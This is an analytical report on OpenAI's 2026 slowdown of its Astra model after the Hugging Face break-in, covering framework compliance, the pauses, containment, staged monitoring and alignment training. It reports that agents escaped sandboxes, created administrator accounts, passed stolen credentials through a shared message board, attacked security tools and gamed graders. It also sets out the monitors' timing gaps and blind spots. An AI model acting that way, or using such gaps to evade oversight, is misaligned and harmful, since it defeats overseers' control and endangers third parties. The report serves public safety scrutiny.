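OpenAI presents the slowdown as required by the framework. In the system card, it writes that the framework calls for safeguards even when Astra is used only inside the company, and that it paused non-compliant work until it could bring that work up to standard. The card does not discuss the instruction to halt. Axios similarly reported on 7 August that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, "as required by the company's preparedness framework".

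A reasonable argument supports this. The halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard, and the company announced stricter controls along with its finding. If those controls were the standard, the halt ended immediately, and any job that met them could go ahead. Under the framework, the advisory group should recommend measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. Until 1 September, OpenAI only suspected that Astra was Critical, and by the time it confirmed the rating, it had already judged the safeguards sufficient for release.

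The case that OpenAI fell short of the rule rests on the wording and dates of its own statements. On 7 August OpenAI wrote that it was "implementing stricter security controls" and listed several, including isolated testing environments and restricted network access. It did not call the list a Critical standard or state how strong each control had to be. On 18 August it wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements over the weeks since the break-in. If it was still defining them on 7 August, the rule, read literally, required a complete halt until it had finished.

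OpenAI came closest to publishing a Critical standard on 1 September, when it described the protection that a model like Astra needs. It said safeguards must stop malicious users from developing such attacks, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. OpenAI gave no measure of how reliably the safeguards must meet these goals. Four days earlier, it had restarted its large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra.

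OpenAI's reading is stronger on the duty to have safeguards during development. If its description of the pauses is accurate, it stopped the work that lacked safeguards. Outsiders cannot tell whether it complied with the instruction to halt. It did if a written Critical standard existed by the time it made its first finding, or if a suspected rating does not trigger the halt, but OpenAI has published neither a dated standard nor its interpretation of the trigger.

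OpenAI had written that it "expect[ed]" to update its rules before any model became Critical. It announced a rewrite on 18 August, but the 2025 version was still in force when it confirmed Astra's rating two weeks later. This did not break a promise, since OpenAI had stated only an expectation. But the update was the obvious place to define a Critical standard, and without it the company was interpreting an unfinished rule while under pressure to release the model the rule applied to.

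OpenAI has been more open about who approved Astra's release than about who allowed its development to continue, although for a Critical model the decision to continue development is at least as important. According to the system card, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient for the public launch. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not disclosed who decided to slow down in August.

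Although the rule was loose, it committed OpenAI to more than its closest rival had promised. Axios noted that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew an earlier commitment to pause training, arguing that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe if others continued. OpenAI's framework has a narrower exception, under which the company may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protections. OpenAI must announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk and stay more protective than the rival. It did not invoke this exception in its August announcements or when it confirmed Astra's rating.

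### The Preparedness team

While OpenAI was applying the framework to its first Critical model, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the Preparedness team, the team most closely associated with the framework. According to The Next Web's account of the report, OpenAI did this at the end of July and gave the team's work on biological and cyber risk to senior staff in existing teams. Dylan Scandinaro, who had joined from Anthropic in February to run the team, moved to studying AI that improves itself.

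OpenAI denied this on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that the research leaders for each tracked category all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web added the denial to its article and acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Another Next Web article, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, repeats the claim of dissolution as fact, so it should not count as separate confirmation.

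The two accounts overlap more than the denial implies, since both describe separate leaders for separate risks. They differ on whether the result is still a team. Specialists who work beside the engineers building a model may spot problems earlier, and their warnings may be harder to ignore than a report from another department. The risk is that the same people become responsible for both releasing the model and judging whether it is dangerous. Jan Leike, who led an earlier OpenAI safety team before leaving in 2024, told the Financial Times that the company was neglecting safety in favour of products.

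Leadership turnover adds to the uncertainty. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the heads of safety and ethics among the senior staff whose departures had become public by mid-August. Jain was therefore new to a role that, according to OpenAI, now coordinated the work on all three tracked categories.

Breaking up the team would not in itself have violated the framework, because the 2025 version sets out no duties for a Preparedness team. It gives the oversight role to the Safety Advisory Group and the leader of the safety organisation. The original 2023 version made the team responsible for technical work on the limits of OpenAI's models, for running evaluations and for compiling reports, according to a passage quoted by thezvi in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*.

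OpenAI could still recognise a dangerous result after the reported break-up of the team. It reached its first finding on Astra about a week later and made it public within a day. This is somewhat reassuring about the process, but a week is too short to show how well the new arrangement works, and the people and tests behind the finding were presumably in place before the end of July.

### The rewrite

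OpenAI said on 18 August that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework. Axios attributed the rewrite to models reaching thresholds the company had only imagined when it wrote the document, and said most of the document dates from 2023. The basic design, with one threshold for release and a higher one for further development, does date from then, but Axios understates the 2025 revision, in which OpenAI dropped two lower risk levels, stopped tracking persuasion and introduced the reports on safeguards.

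The Hugging Face break-in exposed a weakness in that design. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, only High. At that level the framework requires security controls during development, but it requires safeguards against misalignment only for large-scale internal deployment. An evaluation does not clearly count as deployment, even with tens of thousands of agents taking part. OpenAI had already warned in the 2025 text that a model with High hacking ability that could also act alone for long periods might get past sandboxes and monitors, undermining the company's control over every other risk. OpenAI now proposes to bring training and deployment under the same rules, which would address this weakness.

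The rewrite could also weaken or remove the instruction to halt, which no other OpenAI document contains. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes its highest cyber tier in almost the same words as the Critical threshold, but it allows development to continue if OpenAI judges the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI has committed to publishing material changes to that document within 30 days, with reasons. It set no such deadline for the Preparedness Framework, where the advisory group recommends changes and leadership approves them.

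OpenAI appears not to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. It was still using the existing levels on 22 September, when it rated two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, High for cybersecurity.

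## What was paused, what continued and when it restarted

The slowdown consisted of several stoppages that began and ended at different times. In thezvi, Mowshowitz counted three, excluding the quick halt to inference after OpenAI learned of the break-in. The table adds that halt, the lockdown of IM1 and some small runs that OpenAI first mentioned in September. Where OpenAI gave no date, the table shows the limits on the date implied by its other statements.

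| What stopped | Start | End or last known status | Condition for resuming | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier inference in research clusters, for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | About 20 July | Limited code execution returned "fairly quickly"; some workloads still off on 26 August | Individual review of each workload under new controls | Exact dates, number of workloads |
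| RL on the newest models meant for release, including some Astra training | Between about 20 July and 4 August | Over by 18 August, after two weeks | Hardened and red-teamed environments, wider monitoring | Exact dates, which runs, what counted as enough |
| Largest planned RL run | Before 18 August | Restarted 28 August | Tests of model behaviour and safeguards, more evidence of alignment | Start of the hold, original schedule, size of the run |
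| Astra work below the new security bar | 7 August | "Significant number" of workloads still paused on 18 August | Move to environments that met the bar | Number of workloads, end date |
| IM1 and models derived from it | 23 to 25 July | Locked down as of 26 August | Approval for a specific workload, under restrictions | Any plan to use IM1 again |
| Some small experimental training runs | Unknown | On hold on 1 September | Unknown | Number, purpose, reason for the longer hold |

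### Containment in July

OpenAI's responders began stopping ExploitGym runs on 19 July. Early on 20 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, they disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. The same day they blocked all further ExploitGym runs and cut outbound network access for every job in the sandbox system where the agents had worked. They later removed Artifactory from that system.

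These steps were probably part of the pause in frontier inference that OpenAI said it made "immediately following" the incident. Models that only produced text could keep running, but RL and tests that involved running code had to stop. OpenAI soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then went through the remaining workloads one by one. More than five weeks after the halt, it described some of them as "slowly resuming" and others as still needing upgrades.

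Some of this stoppage was unavoidable because agents had taken control of a research cluster, and OpenAI had to rebuild it, along with a database and storage systems. Any company would have stopped work there, so the first halt is weak evidence that OpenAI was willing to slow down. The later holds on Astra and the largest run are better evidence, because Astra was not involved in the break-in.

OpenAI took several days to lock down IM1, its most troublesome model. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all workloads using the IM1 family of models and locked the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to IM1 and models derived from it. OpenAI does not explain what was still running after the first shutdown. On 28 July it told the public that it had deactivated and encrypted IM1 and restricted researchers' access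 to it. The next day, nine days into the response, staff shut down another version from the same family that was still in light use.

OpenAI kept the model but moved the saved versions to restricted storage, removed copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. The company's rules for bringing models back apply to each workload separately, so permission for one experiment would not give researchers general access to the model.

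### The two-week pause in reinforcement learning

This pause made headlines, but OpenAI did not say when it began. TechSpot complained that the company gave no start date for the slowdown and no date for returning to its normal pace. Since the pause was over by 18 August, it must have begun by 4 August. Axios reported on 30 July that Altman had said the break-in forced a pause in training, which suggests a start in July, although he may have meant the inference halt.

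On 10 August Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action if OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta did not respond to the recent incidents, and TechSpot wondered how much this had influenced the slowdown. The threat cannot have caused the RL pause, which had begun at least six days earlier, or the restrictions on Astra, which OpenAI announced on 7 August. It could have influenced how long OpenAI kept its largest run on hold, or its decision to publish a statement.

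OpenAI's descriptions of the pause also differ in scope. On 18 August it referred to RL on "our latest models intended for deployment", which sounds like all RL on those models. On 1 September it wrote that it had paused "certain frontier training (including certain training for Astra)", which could mean that some RL on Astra continued throughout.

Work remained below its earlier pace after the two weeks ended. OpenAI wrote that it then continued "smaller-scale work under stricter controls" while holding back larger runs.

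### The largest run

On 26 August, OpenAI still described its largest planned RL run as on hold, in the same words it had used eight days earlier. It restarted the run on 28 August, ten days after the pacing statement, and disclosed the restart on 1 September. Mowshowitz had guessed that the run was for Astra's successor. OpenAI said the larger runs it had held back were for "future versions of Astra".

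It is unclear whether the run had begun before the hold, because "planned" suggests that it had not and "restarted" suggests that it had. The Sources interview *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash* says the company "delayed a major reinforcement-learning run", which fits either reading. If OpenAI interrupted a run in progress, it lost roughly the length of the hold. If it postponed a run, the time lost depends on the original start date, which OpenAI did not give. The hold lasted more than ten days, and about 39 days if it began with the containment work on 20 July.

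OpenAI also changed how it explained the hold. On 18 August it said it wanted more evidence of alignment before proceeding. On 1 September it wrote that it had held back the larger runs while it "established higher bars for the safety and security of their training environment", and that the large run had restarted once the new requirements were in place. A secure training environment limits what a misaligned model can do, but it does not show that the model is aligned. OpenAI may also have obtained the evidence of alignment, since it had been running smaller tests for that purpose, but it did not say what those tests had shown about the model it was about to train.

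Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, had told Axios that the length of such efforts would depend on market pressures and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. OpenAI's account of the restart doesn't show how much either factor mattered. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, raised a related objection in Nolan's (2026) article *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. He called the temporary changes of pace a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". The largest run illustrates his point, because OpenAI set the condition, judged whether it had met it and announced the result four days after acting on it.

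OpenAI restarted its largest run first and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. Its engineers may have worked on the largest run's environment before upgrading the others, although the company did not say so. Experiments also call for caution on safety grounds, since IM1 was a research model.

On 20 August, eight days before the largest run restarted, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quoted an interview in which Mia Glaese, a safety lead at OpenAI, said that it was "very far from everything running back to normal". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded shortly before Astra's release, that safety, security and alignment were "becoming almost the bottleneck to development".

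### The work that continued

OpenAI never stopped all development. The day after the announcement, Axios wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping". Forlini reported that other research and work on customer products continued, and OpenAI announced no pause in pre-training. Smaller RL runs and evaluations also continued, partly because the company needed them to decide whether the largest run could go ahead.

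Astra was under the tightest restrictions, but work on the model also continued where that work met the security requirements OpenAI had announced on 7 August. The company moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, and by 1 September it had enough further test results to confirm the model's Critical rating. A complete halt would have prevented those tests and much of the work on making the model safer.

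It is hard to say how much the restrictions slowed OpenAI, partly because the company did not publish the number of paused workloads or the computing power they normally used. Mowshowitz thought the restrictions were delaying both Astra and its successor by "a substantial amount". He also thought a sceptic could reasonably expect the pause to come to nothing, or to consist mostly of work OpenAI had to do anyway.

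### From warning to release

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first warning that the model might be Critical and 16 days after the pacing statement. Neither figure is the length of a pause, because work on Astra continued during both periods and the two-week RL pause had begun at least three days before the first warning.

The figures do not measure Astra's delay either. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release, but it did not give the original release date. After the August statement, Mowshowitz noted that the market expected Astra in September. The release on 3 September was therefore no later than outsiders expected at that point, though their expectations may already have included a delay.

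OpenAI went from a public warning about a model's hacking ability to a public release in under four weeks. Whether that was enough time depends on how OpenAI used it. The intervals don't measure the slowdown's effect on later models, where Altman expected it to be felt. The largest run restarted six days before Astra's release, so any delay to it would affect products released afterwards.

### What the pause cost

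OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no figures for the money, computing power or time involved.

The only dollar estimate is for the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the break-in, not for the pause. Experts told Fortune in early August that this computing power had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, as Forlini reported. That range excludes staff time and any cost of delayed training, and the pause could easily have cost more.

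A rough calculation shows the possible scale. Brockman told Stratechery that Astra was the first model OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Leaving 100,000 of them idle for two weeks would waste 33.6 million chip-hours. At an illustrative price of one dollar an hour, that would be $33.6 million, more than twice the upper estimate for the investigation. But OpenAI has not said how many chips the paused runs needed, and it probably did not leave them idle. Altman said the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring, so part of what OpenAI gave up was the work those chips would otherwise have done.

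The staff time taken up by the pause is also hard to estimate. OpenAI wrote on 26 August that it had redirected employees to security, safety and alignment. In one such move, according to Brockman, OpenAI assigned 25% of its production engineers to securing its own systems. He described this as preparation that any company should make for attackers with similar models, so not all of it should be attributed to the pause. The new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers, but OpenAI will keep using that extra compute after training resumes.

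Pausing may also have saved OpenAI money, because it might have had to discard a model it kept training without fixing the problems first. Joshua Saxe, in a post quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, argued that OpenAI was acting in its own interest, because models that regularly break out of their containers are less useful and expose the company to legal risk. Mowshowitz mostly agreed that OpenAI had little choice, but still gave it credit for stopping.

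### Whether this was OpenAI's first pause

Forlini reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety, and The Deep View, an AI newsletter, also called the deliberate pause a first for the company. OpenAI's statement did not include this claim. The claim is true of training, as far as the public record shows, but too broad for development as a whole.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, described an earlier pause. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, staff saw failures that existing tests had not caught, and the company paused access to the model. It then built new tests, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring before restoring limited access. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) added that the model had escaped a sandbox and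 posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Because OpenAI stopped using an unreleased model over safety failures, this was a pause in development in the ordinary sense, though much smaller than the August slowdown.

A year earlier, Altman had postponed the release of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, for more safety tests. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* reported that this was the model's second delay. This delay is a weaker precedent because Altman announced that the release would be later and did not mention halting training.

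There may also have been pauses that nobody announced. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI had had failed training runs before, as presumably had its rivals. He added that Anthropic had disclosed having to rewind the training of its Mythos model after a serious alignment mistake. Stopping a run to fix a fault is routine engineering, but the August 2026 slowdown was unusual because OpenAI held back training across several models and publicly gave safety as the reason.

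Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested on 10 August, before OpenAI had disclosed the RL pause, that Astra "may be the first public example" of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. The word "public" matters because Anthropic disclosed a training pause of its own at the start of September, as Nolan reported. Two incidents reported in late July triggered that pause, which covered unreleased models and lasted several weeks. In one of the incidents, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

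Nolan gives no exact dates for Anthropic's pause, only that it lasted several weeks between late July and the end of August. It probably overlapped with OpenAI's pause and may have lasted longer. On 14 August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its risk report. OpenAI was therefore the first of the two to announce a training pause, though Anthropic may have started its pause earlier.

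## New limits, monitoring and powers to stop a run

During the pauses, OpenAI rebuilt much of the environment in which it trains and tests models. It also extended monitoring to work it had not monitored before and began rewriting its rules on how staff respond to an alert. This work was unfinished when OpenAI restarted its largest RL run on 28 August. The table shows how far each part had got by 26 August, based on OpenAI's technical report and its August posts.

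| Part | In place by 26 August | Still being developed |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Requirement for stronger sandboxes; tighter limits on internet access; removal of some shared services | Isolation or replacement of the remaining shared services |
| Security testing | Assessments by existing security and red teams | Continuous testing by OpenAI's own models |
| Monitoring of models | Requirement to monitor tool-using RL and evaluations for models at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above | Coverage of every workload in which a model has tools |
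| Stopping a run | Round-the-clock paging; expectation that staff pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem | Company-wide tool for halting evaluations; automatic stop if nobody responds |
| Incident rules | A general plan for AI safety incidents | Severity levels, named teams and decision rights for misalignment |

OpenAI's technical report lists items from both columns under "Changes made", which makes the programme look more complete than it was. A requirement can also take effect before most work meets it, so OpenAI kept non-compliant jobs switched off.

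### Containing the models

Much of the security work is meant to close indirect routes to the internet, like the one the agents found through Artifactory in July.

Code that a model writes must now run in a more strongly isolated sandbox. For high-risk code, this means a virtual machine with restricted access to the computer it runs on. OpenAI applies the same requirement to ordinary software that handles a model's output, because a malicious file can take over the program that opens it.

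OpenAI bars high-risk jobs from both direct and indirect internet access, because a sandbox whose own connection is blocked could still get online through a cloud account or a private network link. These jobs can get web material only from a service that supplies stored copies. Other research jobs can fetch live pages only with OpenAI's case-by-case approval. Further controls are designed to prevent jobs from changing their own network limits.

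OpenAI is also removing shared services that might be vulnerable and cutting back standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds even when it doesn't need them. Artifactory was a vulnerable shared service with standing privileges, so a flaw that one agent found was useful to all the others.

The strictest rules cover any workload involving Astra or a model specialised in hacking, along with all other cyber-related work. They therefore apply even to a less capable model when its task is to attack software. This closes a gap, since none of the models in the July attack had a Critical rating.

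OpenAI wants to test these defences continuously because engineers keep changing the system, and several harmless-looking changes made weeks apart can combine to create a vulnerability. In August, human-led teams were doing the first assessments while OpenAI built tools that would let its own models attack the environment repeatedly to find such vulnerabilities before attackers do.

### Why the barriers have to be independent

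On 9 July an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, but the agent then got out through Artifactory. OpenAI says each security goal now needs several overlapping, independent controls because any one of them may fail.

Barriers give much more protection together if they fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has a one in ten chance of getting through each of three barriers. If the barriers fail independently, it gets through all three one time in a thousand. If all three rely on the same server, an agent that takes over the server gets past all of them, and the chance rises to about one in ten.

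The benefit of using several barriers also shrinks as models improve. If a better model has a one in two chance of getting past each barrier, it gets past three independent ones one time in eight. Defences that were strong enough for one model can be too weak for its successor, as Astra's Sandbox Bench result suggested.

OpenAI now puts two separate network controls around high-risk code, one at the sandbox and one across the wider cluster of machines. It also assumes that models may attack the security tools, as the July agents did when they obtained credentials for one. Its additions include tripwires, decoys that set off an alarm when something accesses them.

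On 23 October, OpenAI described offline environments for training and evaluating frontier models, and a large-scale effort to use its strongest models to attack those environments. It reported that the attacking agents found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new paths and communicate between isolated tasks. These are the same kinds of failure as in July. It is far better to find them in a deliberate test than in an incident, but the findings suggest that hardening the environment had not been enough on its own.

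### From a flagged token to a paused run

Containment limits what a misbehaving model can reach. OpenAI also needs to notice the misbehaviour, and the system it described on 18 August works in stages:

1. Activation classifiers run at every token the model generates.
2. When they flag a possible problem, automated investigators look more closely. They examine what the model did with its tools, whatever reasoning is available and the whole sequence of events, searching for signs such as unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. Later investigators use more computing power than earlier ones.
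3. The system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity has surfaced.
4. If it identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, at any hour.
5. If those teams cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes of the page that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

An alert may take 30 minutes to arrive and staff may spend another 30 deciding what to do, so a dangerous run could continue for an hour without anyone missing a deadline. That hour starts only when the monitoring system flags a concern, and no deadline limits how long a problem can go undetected before then. Either step could also take longer than 30 minutes, because the first limit is a target and the second depends on staff doing what OpenAI expects of them.

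An hour is short compared with the July attack as a whole, in which the agents spent days preparing, but long compared with some of the steps. In OpenAI's event log, a Hugging Face server first disclosed confidential settings to an agent at 04:38 on 11 July, and working credentials were on the agents' message board by 05:04. An alert triggered by the disclosure could have met its target and still arrived after the credentials had spread. To prevent that sort of harm, the monitor has to detect the agents' preparations.

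The 30-minute rule would have made more difference on 19 July, if it had applied to that day's alert. More than five hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs. Under the rule, staff would have had to pause the work by about 12:33, two hours before the agents had read OpenAI's stored secrets. But the alert came from a security tool that monitors computers and accounts, and OpenAI described the rule for the system that monitors models. On 26 August, it was still working out which security signals should trigger the same kind of escalation.

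#### Why it works in stages

Running a large AI investigator over everything a model does would be expensive and would probably produce many false alarms. The classifiers cost less, so OpenAI can run them all the time and use the investigators only on what the classifiers flag. In a hypothetical day of 100,000 agent runs, if the classifiers flagged 1% and the investigators cleared 99% of those, staff would receive ten alerts instead of a thousand. OpenAI gave no false-alarm rate in August.

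Each filter added to the monitoring system is another chance to lose a real warning, because a warning has to pass every stage before it reaches a person. Security barriers are different, since each one added is another that an attacker has to get past. If three monitoring stages each recognise 95% of real cases, and their mistakes are unrelated, about 86% get through. OpenAI therefore needs to know how many real cases the whole chain misses, which testing one stage at a time will not show.

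In August, OpenAI promised to publish more about its monitoring system, and it did so ten weeks later. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People still handle the response after these layers. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, has red teams attack it, and audits current internal traffic. The audits are useful because they can find real cases that the classifiers never flagged.

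### What OpenAI monitors

Before the incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal coding agents and frontier RL runs, which it considered riskiest because they combined capable models with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. The ExploitGym runs also had this combination, but they were unmonitored. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that keeping close track of agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring", as Forlini reported.

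OpenAI now requires monitoring for all RL training and evaluations in which a model at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above uses tools. On 7 August it added a broader rule for Astra, which requires monitoring of all inference with tools, including when staff use the model for everyday research. The rule does not cover inference without tools, although The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes it as covering all inference.

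The rule applies based on a model's capability, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. This is an improvement because a rule limited to future products would have missed IM1. The rule should also cover training runs like those in May and June in which agents first built a message board.

It excludes weaker models and all models without tools. Excluding models without tools is sensible because they have far fewer ways to act on other systems. The capability cut-off is harder to apply because a model improves during training and may cross it partway through a run. In its August posts, OpenAI did not explain how it decides when a model has crossed the cut-off. It did say that it aimed to cover every workload in which a model has tools, which would remove the need for a cut-off.

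### The limits of written reasoning

Much of this monitoring relies on the model's chain of thought, which is an imperfect guide to its aims. Pachocki replied that OpenAI had designed its training with that risk in mind, Forlini reported.

One part of that design is to avoid grading the chain of thought during RL. If a grader rewards reasoning that looks acceptable, the model may learn to write acceptable-looking reasoning without behaving any better. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally let graders see the reasoning of some recent models during training, and it presented evidence that this had not damaged its ability to monitor them. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Anthropic has made the same mistake.

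Pachocki's answer may also become less reassuring over time. In November, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which he co-wrote. It examines how pre-training, model design, RL and model-generated training data affect monitorability. The researchers used indirect measures that they call imperfect, but concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable. Astra already showed some loss of monitorability. Since pre-training and model design contribute to the problem, careful RL can't be expected to solve it.

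OpenAI's system also uses evidence other than the model's written reasoning. The classifiers read internal activity instead of text, and the investigators check what the model did with its tools. The system will have to rely more on these sources if written reasoning becomes less informative.

### What monitoring costs

OpenAI's estimate of roughly 20% overhead applies only to the inference being monitored, and the figure varies widely between workloads. The effect on a whole job depends on how much of the job is monitored inference. In an RL run, generating attempts counts as inference, but adjusting the model does not.

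Suppose monitored inference makes up 60% of a job's computing (an illustrative figure, as OpenAI published none). Monitoring then adds 20% of 60%, or 12%, so a job that used 100 units of computing now needs 112. With computing fixed at 100 units, OpenAI can do 100/112 of the work it did before, or about 11% less. An evaluation consisting entirely of monitored inference needs 20% more computing, so OpenAI can do about 17% less of that work with the same amount of computing.

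eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes the cost as a 20% increase in computing "during development". That would be right only if all development consisted of monitored inference. Pre-training, for example, involves little inference, so the new monitoring adds little or nothing to it. A company spokesperson told The Register that OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers, The Next Web reported, but the company did not disclose what share of its total computing it monitors. Without that share, nobody outside can work out the cost to OpenAI as a whole.

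The monitoring overhead could still slow research more than the two-week RL pause that made headlines. In the 60% example, doing 11% less work for a year is equivalent to losing between five and six weeks. OpenAI can offset the loss by buying more chips or making its monitors more efficient, but some overhead will remain for as long as it monitors.

### Who may stop a run, and who may restart it

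On-call staff left the evaluation running in June. Under the new rule, staff need a conclusive reason to let work continue after the most severe alerts, whereas previously they needed a reason to stop it. Anyone who is paged can also end the experiment, because finding someone with authority at night or on a weekend could take up the half-hour.

The word "conclusively" sets a demanding standard. If false alarms are common, keeping to it will interrupt a lot of legitimate research.

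The wider incident plan was less advanced. On 26 August, OpenAI was still adding a procedure for misalignment to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan, as misalignment did not fit neatly into its categories of safety and security incidents. OpenAI says the procedure will set severity levels and the response each one requires. Behaviour that may call for escalation includes trying to get past a boundary, coordinating with other agents without permission and getting around another company's security. Reports can come from employees as well as the monitoring system, which should help if another team notices something like the message board one team saw in May.

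OpenAI plans three levels of response to problems in RL runs: containing the problem immediately, correcting it while training continues, or correcting it after the run ends and before the next one starts. The last option means finishing a run in which the model is known to misbehave. That may be reasonable for a minor fault, but the July attack grew partly out of behaviors that training had reinforced over time. Much depends on how OpenAI decides which level applies, and it did not publish those criteria with the plan.

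OpenAI also promised to clarify who decides to pause work, isolate systems, notify affected companies and approve a restart. In its summary post, OpenAI described this as clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it", but didn't name the people or their positions. The rules on restarting matter as much as those on stopping, because a rule that only made stopping easier would not have prevented the restart on 7 July. OpenAI restarted its largest run two days after saying these rules were unfinished. It may have settled who could approve that run, but it has not said who approved it.

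### Stopping automatically

OpenAI described fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as its "end goal". In August it was building a way to end evaluations if paged staff did not respond within a short time. Automatic shutdown would remove the delay while people investigate and any temptation to let a valuable run finish. But a false alarm could also stop a large run before anyone had checked the alarm, so OpenAI needs a very accurate monitor before it can make shutdown fully automatic.

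OpenAI was also developing a tool to halt groups of evaluations at once, selected by the type of job, agent or task. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that appears to be the result, though it covers more than evaluations. The system, also called Control Room, connects every research inference workload, including inference during training, and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. In July, responders did not completely block ExploitGym until the next day.

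The 35 seconds start when someone decides to act, so Control Room does not shorten the half-hour target for an alert or the half-hour that staff have to investigate. Most of the remaining delay is now in noticing and assessing a problem. OpenAI designed Control Room to keep working when other systems fail and, if it goes down itself, to stop model output. Such an outage would interrupt research, but that is much safer than leaving models running with no central way to stop them.

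On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for tracking, investigating and publicly disclosing cases, along with six reports on behaviour it had seen over the previous six months. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes containment, monitoring, incident response and disclosure together, from training to deployment. This is close to what OpenAI had said its revised Preparedness Framework would do, but the post is explanatory and does not replace the framework's rules.

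## Alignment training and the evidence for releasing Astra

Containment and monitoring limit what a misbehaving model can do, and OpenAI also changed its training to make misbehavior less likely. OpenAI says a model's underlying alignment is the main way to prevent this kind of harm after release, with monitoring as an extra layer. Its case for releasing Astra therefore depends heavily on tests of the model's behavior. On 1 September, two days before the release, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, the standard in its Preparedness Framework.

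### What OpenAI changed in training

If a grader checks only the final answer, an agent that breaks into a server to get the answer scores as well as one that solves the problem. On 26 August OpenAI said it was making wider use of graders that judge both how an agent did a task and whether it finished. These graders also reward an agent for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

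Rewarding an agent for stopping can discourage cheating. Suppose a task is impossible to solve honestly, an answer marked correct earns 1 point, and getting caught cheating loses 1 point. If the grader catches a share *d* of cheating, cheating earns 1 − 2*d* points on average. When stopping earns nothing, cheating scores higher unless the grader catches at least half of it. When stopping earns 0.3 points, the grader only has to catch 35%. A bigger reward would lower that figure further, but it could also teach agents to give up on hard tasks they might have solved. Avoiding this requires identifying which tasks are impossible, and even estimates of how many ExploitGym tasks are impossible differ.

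Judging the method carries its own risk, because if a model can deceive the new graders, training will reward it for doing so. OpenAI is now using more of the kind of check that the July agents imagined and tried to fool. It lists reducing the exploitation of graders among its training goals but doesn't describe how it tests the graders against a model trying to deceive them.

OpenAI was making two other changes in direct response to the events of July. It was building RL environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, including those from other agents. This should help with cases like the one in which an agent took another agent's "GO" as permission to attack. It was also developing environments in which an agent must stay within its original task and permissions over a long period, even if it finds exposed credentials or other agents try to persuade it to do otherwise.

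OpenAI's new severity thresholds for intervening in an RL run work only if someone measures the behaviour during the run. OpenAI learned from a review after the attack that probing had risen during IM1's training.

OpenAI is also making changes before and after RL. In pre-training, it is adding material about destructive actions, unauthorised access and harm to third parties, and filtering out model-generated data that could pass on bad behaviour. It now runs alignment tests on unreleased models too, including those whose output it uses to train other models. OpenAI required Astra models to pass alignment tests before staff could use them widely as coding agents.

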